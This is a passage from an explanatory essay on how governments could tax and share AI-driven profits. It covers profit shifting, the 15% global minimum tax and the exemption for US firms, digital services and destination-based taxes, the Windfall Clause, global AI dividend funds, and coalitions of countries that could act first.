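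Keeping people in these services would be expensive. Health care and education already account for about 24% of American GDP, and that share would probably rise if machines made everything else cheaper. Governments would have to pay for these services while collecting less tax from wages. Politicians could also cut these jobs in any budget, just as they can cut cash payments, though parents would probably notice a missing teacher. The approach is also harder to extend to goods traded internationally. A hospital in Ohio can keep its nurses whatever hospitals in other countries do, because patients need care nearby, but a shirt factory that keeps its staff still has to compete with automated factories abroad.

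## Taxes, funds and agreements that reach across borders

An automated shirt factory abroad can take customers from one that keeps its staff, and whole countries face the same competition. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this could undermine the remedies they propose, which include mandatory human oversight and progressive taxes on income generated by AI. If only some countries accept the cost of these measures, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence. The researchers expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

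Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One restrains automation and grows by 2% a year, while the other grows by 5%. After 20 years the cautious country's economy is 56% the size of the other's. Its people may be content with that, but their government would have less weight in trade talks and less money for defence.

A country that lets firms automate freely and only shares the proceeds avoids this, but it can lose those proceeds if firms move their machines to a country with lower taxes or report their profits elsewhere.

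### How easily profits and machines move

Companies can shift profit between countries through trade between their subsidiaries. Suppose an AI company's French subsidiary would earn a profit of $100 million but pays $90 million of it to a sister company in a tax haven for the right to use the AI model. France can then tax only $10 million. Tax law requires the subsidiaries to use the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on, but nobody else sells that model, so inspectors have no market price to compare the fee with.

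*The future of US international corporate tax reform* (Clausing, 2026) finds that American multinationals booked over 40% of their foreign income in eight low-tax places in 2023. They reported more profit in Singapore, which has about 6 million people, than in China, India, Japan and South Korea combined. Their profit averaged $37,000 per employee worldwide, but $8 million per employee in typical tax havens with little real business.

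In *Balancing profit shifting and investment*, Bilicka, Devereux and Güçeri estimate from British tax returns that multinationals report 2.4% less profit when the tax rate rises by one percentage point. Earlier studies of individual firms found about half that effect, mainly because they left out firms that had already shifted all their profit.

A country where multinationals report £100 billion of profit collects £25 billion at a 25% rate. If it raised the rate to 26%, reported profit would fall to £97.6 billion and the tax would bring in just under £25.4 billion. The government would gain less than £0.4 billion, compared with £1 billion if reported profit had not changed.

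Bilicka and colleagues estimate that the same tax rise cuts investment by 1.8% among firms that don't shift profits but by only 0.8% among those that do, because the tax rate matters less to firms that avoid tax. Curbing avoidance therefore raises revenue but makes investment more expensive for the firms that were avoiding tax.

These averages come from an economy with factories, shops and offices. A company whose profit comes mainly from an AI model can probably shift that profit more easily than a carmaker can, because it can assign ownership of the model to any subsidiary. A common tax rate would also have different effects in different countries, according to Brookings' *Corporate tax responsiveness varies across countries*.

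### The 15% minimum tax

Over 135 countries agreed in 2021 to limit tax competition with a global minimum tax, often called Pillar Two. It applies to multinationals with more than €750 million in annual revenue, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. If a group pays less than 15% tax on its profit in any country, a government can charge a top-up tax to cover the difference.

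Suppose a German group's subsidiary on a low-tax island earns $200 million with hardly any staff and pays 5%, or $10 million. Raising its rate to the 15% minimum requires a top-up of 10%, or $20 million. The island can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, Germany can. If the parent company's country has no such rule, a backstop lets other countries where the group operates charge the tax. Because the company pays 15% either way, the island gains nothing by leaving the money for Germany.

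In the shoe example, a firm kept 26.25 per pair by producing at home and 27.55 by producing in a country with a 5% tax. At a 15% rate, it would keep 24.65 abroad, so it would produce at home.

But the rules exempt some income from real activity. Legal 500's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) predicts that this will influence where companies put staff and equipment. The exemption will eventually cover income equal to 5% of local payroll plus 5% of the value of physical assets. If the island's $200 million came from a $2 billion data centre, $100 million would be exempt and the top-up would fall to $10 million. Firms that automate have smaller payrolls but more machinery, which also counts towards the exemption, so governments could still use low taxes to compete for data centres and robot factories.

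A 15% minimum tax would not raise enough to replace the taxes people now pay on their wages. Even if machines earned 80% of national income and the tax covered all of it, it would raise 12% of national income, slightly less than a UBI of $1,000 a month would cost in the United States. Governments can charge more than 15%, but that gives companies a reason to report profits in countries that charge only the minimum. In simulations by Bilicka and colleagues, the best minimum was 18% for a country with a 30% corporate tax and 13% for one with a 20% tax. They weighed revenue against lost investment, and a country that relied mainly on taxes from machines might weigh them differently.

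More than 60 countries had introduced the global minimum tax by August 2026, according to Legal 500. They include Singapore and Switzerland, which used to attract companies with low rates. The OECD, which organised the agreement, estimated that the tax would cut profit shifting by about half, as cited by Clausing.

Top-up tax goes first to the country where a company books its profit. The Philippines could collect it from a lightly taxed subsidiary in Manila, but not from an American firm that uses data centres abroad to serve former clients of Manila's call centres.

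### The exemption for American companies

Most of the largest AI companies are American, and the minimum tax now treats American groups differently. Joe Biden's government helped negotiate the 2021 agreement, but Congress never put it into law. Donald Trump rejected it in January 2025. Republicans in Congress then drafted a "revenge tax" on investors from countries that used the backstop against American companies. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) argues that the European Union's market is big enough that it could have applied the backstop anyway, but that it held back for fear of retaliation.

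In January 2026 the 147 countries in the OECD's tax group accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement (OECD, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*). Under it, other countries can no longer charge a top-up tax on the low-taxed profits that American groups book in third countries. Britain could previously tax such profits when a British holding company owned the subsidiary (Bloomberg Tax, *UK, EU Must Grapple With Implications of OECD Side-by-Side Deal*).

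Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups. Hoekstra (2026), answering for the European Commission, confirmed this for the EU. Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026) reports that Ireland is writing both the exemption and its own continuing top-up into law. According to Bruegel, 46 jurisdictions had a domestic top-up tax by January, including most of those with little or no corporate tax.

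The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at about 14%, but it applies to the average rate a company pays across all foreign countries. Suppose an American company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 28% and $100 million in a haven with no tax and no top-up. It has paid $28 million on $200 million, or 14%, so it owes nothing more. A German rival with the same profits would owe $15 million on its income in the haven.

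Opinions differ on how much the exemption for American companies matters. Bloomberg Government's *US Tax Carveout Is a Good Step Toward Needed Cross-Border Work* argues that these companies would owe little top-up tax anyway, because they usually pay more than the minimum. They also have less reason to shift profits abroad, since the United States now taxes domestic profits at 21% and foreign ones at 14% or more, compared with 35% and 0% before 2018 (Armitage and Perez, 2026, in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*). But their effective tax rate in Bermuda and Cyprus was below 2% in 2023, before most of the new rules took effect. If the exemption gives American companies a lasting advantage, other governments may weaken their own rules to match. The OECD plans a formal review of the exemption's effects, due in 2029.

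Clausing proposes that Congress tax American companies' foreign profits country by country, at about 23% to 25%, and adopt the backstop. She estimates that these measures, combined with a higher domestic rate and other changes, would raise about $4 trillion over ten years. Passing them would require a very different Congress.

### Taxing where the customers are

A company can move its headquarters, patents and data centres, but it can't easily move its customers. Several kinds of tax use this fact.

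Digital services taxes charge large technology companies a small percentage of their revenue from local users. More than a dozen countries have such taxes, mostly covering advertising, search and online marketplaces. Because the taxes apply to revenue rather than profit, a 3% charge takes 30% of the profit of a company with a 10% margin, and a company that loses money still pays.

The United States treats digital services taxes as an attack on its companies. In June 2026 Trump threatened any country that imposed one with a "100% TARIFF on any and all Goods", according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The Supreme Court had struck down many of his earlier tariffs in February, so his power to do this was uncertain. But US pressure has worked before. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after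 Trump broke off trade talks.

The 2021 agreement included a less confrontational version, known as Pillar One, which would have let countries tax part of the largest companies' profits based on where those companies made their sales. The draft rules applied to a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue. A company with $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit would have $20 billion above that line, so countries would share the right to tax $5 billion. A country that accounted for 4% of the company's sales could tax $200 million, raising $50 million at a 25% rate.

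Pillar One needed American approval and never took effect. *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* (Pinner, 2026) reports that in October 2026 member countries asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy. Governments are also negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations. *UN tax convention* (2025), from the campaign group Tax Justice Network, calls it the biggest change ever to global tax rules. Some governments want the convention to oblige countries to renegotiate their existing tax treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. Without the United States, a convention would have trouble reaching the companies that matter most.

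A country could also base its whole corporate tax on where customers are. Under a destination-based cash-flow tax, firms pay tax on what they sell at home after deducting wages and local purchases. They pay nothing on exports and can't deduct imports. Suppose an accounting firm charges local clients £100, pays its staff £50 and spends £30 on a foreign AI agent. An ordinary 25% profit tax takes a quarter of the remaining £20, or £5. The cash-flow tax takes a quarter of £50, or £12.50, because the firm can't deduct the £30. The tax is the same wherever the AI company keeps its patents or reports its profit. Economists expect the country's currency to rise and make imports cheaper, which would offset much of the extra cost to the accountants.

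The full American version proposed by the economists William Gale, Adam Looney and Elena Patel would raise over $4.7 trillion in ten years, but only about $1.5 trillion without the border rules, according to Brookings' *Corporate tax reform in the wake of the 2025 tax law*. The border rules raise so much because the United States imports more than it exports. A country with a trade surplus would lose revenue from them. House Republicans proposed a similar tax in 2016 but dropped it the next year after retailers campaigned against it.

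Most countries already tax sales where the customer is, through value-added tax (VAT), and many charge it on foreign digital services. The main difference is that firms can't deduct wages under VAT. If the accounting firm replaced its staff with software, it would have no wages to deduct, and the two taxes would be almost the same. VAT on imported AI services is probably the most practical option for a poorer country. Local and foreign suppliers pay the same rate, so it is harder for Washington to call the tax discriminatory. But it raises prices for local clients and brings in little revenue where people have little to spend.

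### Shares that pay wherever a firm moves

If a country taxes a factory's $100 million annual profit at 25%, it gets $25 million a year until the factory leaves. If its public fund owns a quarter of the firm instead, it can keep receiving dividends after the move. A 15% tax in the new host country would leave $85 million, and the fund would get $21.25 million of that if the firm paid it all out.

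The safety of foreign shares depends on relations with the country that hosts the firm. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The American revenge tax would have covered foreign governments and their wealth funds as well as private investors, so a country's public fund and its pension savers could both have lost income because of their government's tax policy.

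Buying shares also takes money, which the countries with the most to lose don't have. To pay each of Malawi's 21 million people $100 a year from a fund that paid out 4% annually, the country would need assets of about $53 billion, more than four times its yearly output. Unless someone gives shares to poorer countries, cross-border ownership is mainly available to people who are already fairly rich.

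### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any profit so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain it. Companies would sign before knowing whether they will make such a profit. The money would go towards benefiting humanity in general, with particular attention to people AI had harmed.

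The payments rise in bands, like income tax, but the bands depend on the size of the world economy. The last column applies the scale to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that world output that year will be $268 trillion, in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this band | Payment on a $5 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
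| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 |

The total is about $488 billion, just under 10% of the profit. If the world had 10 billion people by then, that would be about $49 each. Today's companies would owe almost nothing under this scale. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company that earned $200 billion would owe $800 million, about 10 cents for each person alive.

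The main argument for signing early is that a promise to share enormous profits costs a company little while such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning enough by 2060 to owe $488 billion every year from then on. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise would cost it about $650 million, or 60% more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They compare the promise to share options, which cost a company little when it grants them but can be worth billions later. American courts judge such decisions by what managers knew at the time, so shareholders would probably find the promise hard to challenge.

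A shared promise might also make competition between AI developers less reckless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies that take risks to win a race for a prize. If the winner has to give part of the prize away, each company has less reason to take those risks. Companies that dislike the causes the money supports benefit less from signing.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, but point out that a clause needs only the companies' consent and can send money to any country. They also worry that companies would evade it through loopholes or accounting. Companies might owe nothing even without evasion. If 20 companies each earned $250 billion in 2060, their total profit would be the same $5 trillion, but none would pay anything because each would fall below the first threshold of $268 billion. A clause that counted the whole industry's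 profits would close this gap, but each company would then need its rivals' accounts to work out what it owed.

The promise costs more as the chance of success rises, so the best time to sign may already have passed. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is probably the closest existing equivalent, though its value depends on the company's share price rather than its profits.

### A dividend for the whole world

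Hertz proposes an International AI Dividend Fund, which would collect a modest levy on the largest AI and cloud companies' profits or computing use and pay the countries that automation hits hardest. She calls it imperfect and politically difficult. *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, by the campaign group Equal Right, proposes a broader fund. AI developers would pay it 10% to 15% of their revenue above $1 billion, and it could also draw on taxes on AI chips, royalties for training data or shares in the companies.

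At first, a worldwide payment would be too small for most people to notice. Sanders's proposed fund would pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each American. Divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, the same sum would be about $43 each. A 10% levy would need $3.5 trillion of AI sales above the threshold to raise that much. Equal Right expects the levy to raise tens of billions of dollars at present, and $50 billion would be about $6 for each person in the world.

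If the same $350 billion went to people with the least, it could support nearly 1.3 billion of them at the rate paid in the long-term Kenyan trial, which gives adults $0.75 a day, or about $274 a year. An equal payment to everyone in the world is fairer in principle and harder for politicians to attack as charity, but at this scale it would do far less good than one aimed at the poorest countries.

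A fund that paid governments could recreate the problem of oil wealth, because rulers would receive money that did not depend on their people's work. Paying people directly by phone would avoid some of this. It would be hard to tell which countries automation had hit hardest, since exports and jobs fall for many reasons.

Someone would also have to run the fund. At the International Monetary Fund, members' votes depend largely on the size of their economies, and the United States has about 16.5% of the votes. Major decisions need 85%, so the United States can block them alone. If a global AI fund copied this system, the countries where the AI companies are based would control the payments. If it gave every person an equal say, those countries might not join.

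### Conditions on foreign investment

A country that hosts data centres can bargain with companies before they build. Malaysia attaches conditions to foreign AI investment. Google has committed $15 billion there and promised RM600 million for water supply in the state of Negeri Sembilan and advanced AI training for 1,000 people. Malaysia's government is also studying an AI wealth fund.

RM600 million is roughly $150 million, or 1% of the investment. That is a one-time sum of about $4 for each of 35 million Malaysians. The water system will still be useful if Google leaves, but residents receive no share of the data centres' earnings and have no say in what the centres do.

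Botswana got far more from its diamonds. The government and the mining company De Beers each own half of the company that runs the main mines, and the state receives about four fifths of the profit through dividends, taxes and royalties. De Beers could not dig those diamonds anywhere else, whereas Google could have put its data centres in Thailand or Indonesia. A company can't move a finished data centre, but it needs to replace the chips every five years or so, and each time it can reconsider where to put the new ones.

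Neighbouring countries could agree on minimum conditions, such as a 10% public stake in every large data centre. Each would be tempted to offer investors a better deal in private, and the others might not find out because investment contracts are often secret.

### Whether a few countries could act first

An agreement doesn't need every country at the start if its members control something that companies can't do without. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States hosts most of the leading AI developers and more data centres than any other country. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands joined American limits on selling chip-making equipment to China, which shows that a few governments can coordinate on chip supply when they see a shared interest.

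Suppose such a group charged a 10% levy on computing. If a country outside the group could provide the same computing for 5% more than the untaxed price, companies would save money by moving their computing there. Members could stop this by charging the levy on AI services sold to their residents from outside the group, as the minimum tax's backstop does with profits. A country that refused to join would then lose revenue to members without attracting many data centres.

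The minimum tax shows that countries can start without waiting for the United States or China. The EU adopted it in late 2022, and dozens of countries followed. But the United States was powerful enough to win an exemption from the backstop, which shows the weakness of this method. A group without the United States would have plenty of customers but few of the leading AI companies, and it would have to accept some risk of tariffs.

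The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed at first. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay to phase them out. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. But the industry making these chemicals was small, and its largest producers were already developing substitutes. AI companies have no comparable reason to welcome a levy.

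Collecting the money would also take capable officials. The US Internal Revenue Service lost 27% of its staff between January and December 2025, according to Armitage and Perez. Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, in *More Is Not Always Better*, find that the EU's many rules against tax avoidance closed some routes for shifting profit but brought in limited extra revenue compared with the complexity they added. A levy on computing might be easier to check, because a large data centre is hard to hide and uses a lot of electricity.

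Sharing the proceeds among countries would be harder than collecting them. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and created an authority to share the income from mining them. Rich countries objected to the terms, a 1994 agreement softened them, and the United States has never joined the convention. Under the minimum tax, by contrast, each government keeps what it collects.

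Since 1970, rich countries have also had a target of giving 0.7% of their national income in aid. In 2024 only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met it, and the main donor countries together gave about $212 billion. If all the main donors had met the target, they would have given about $450 billion, more than a global fund the size of Sanders's would pay out each year.
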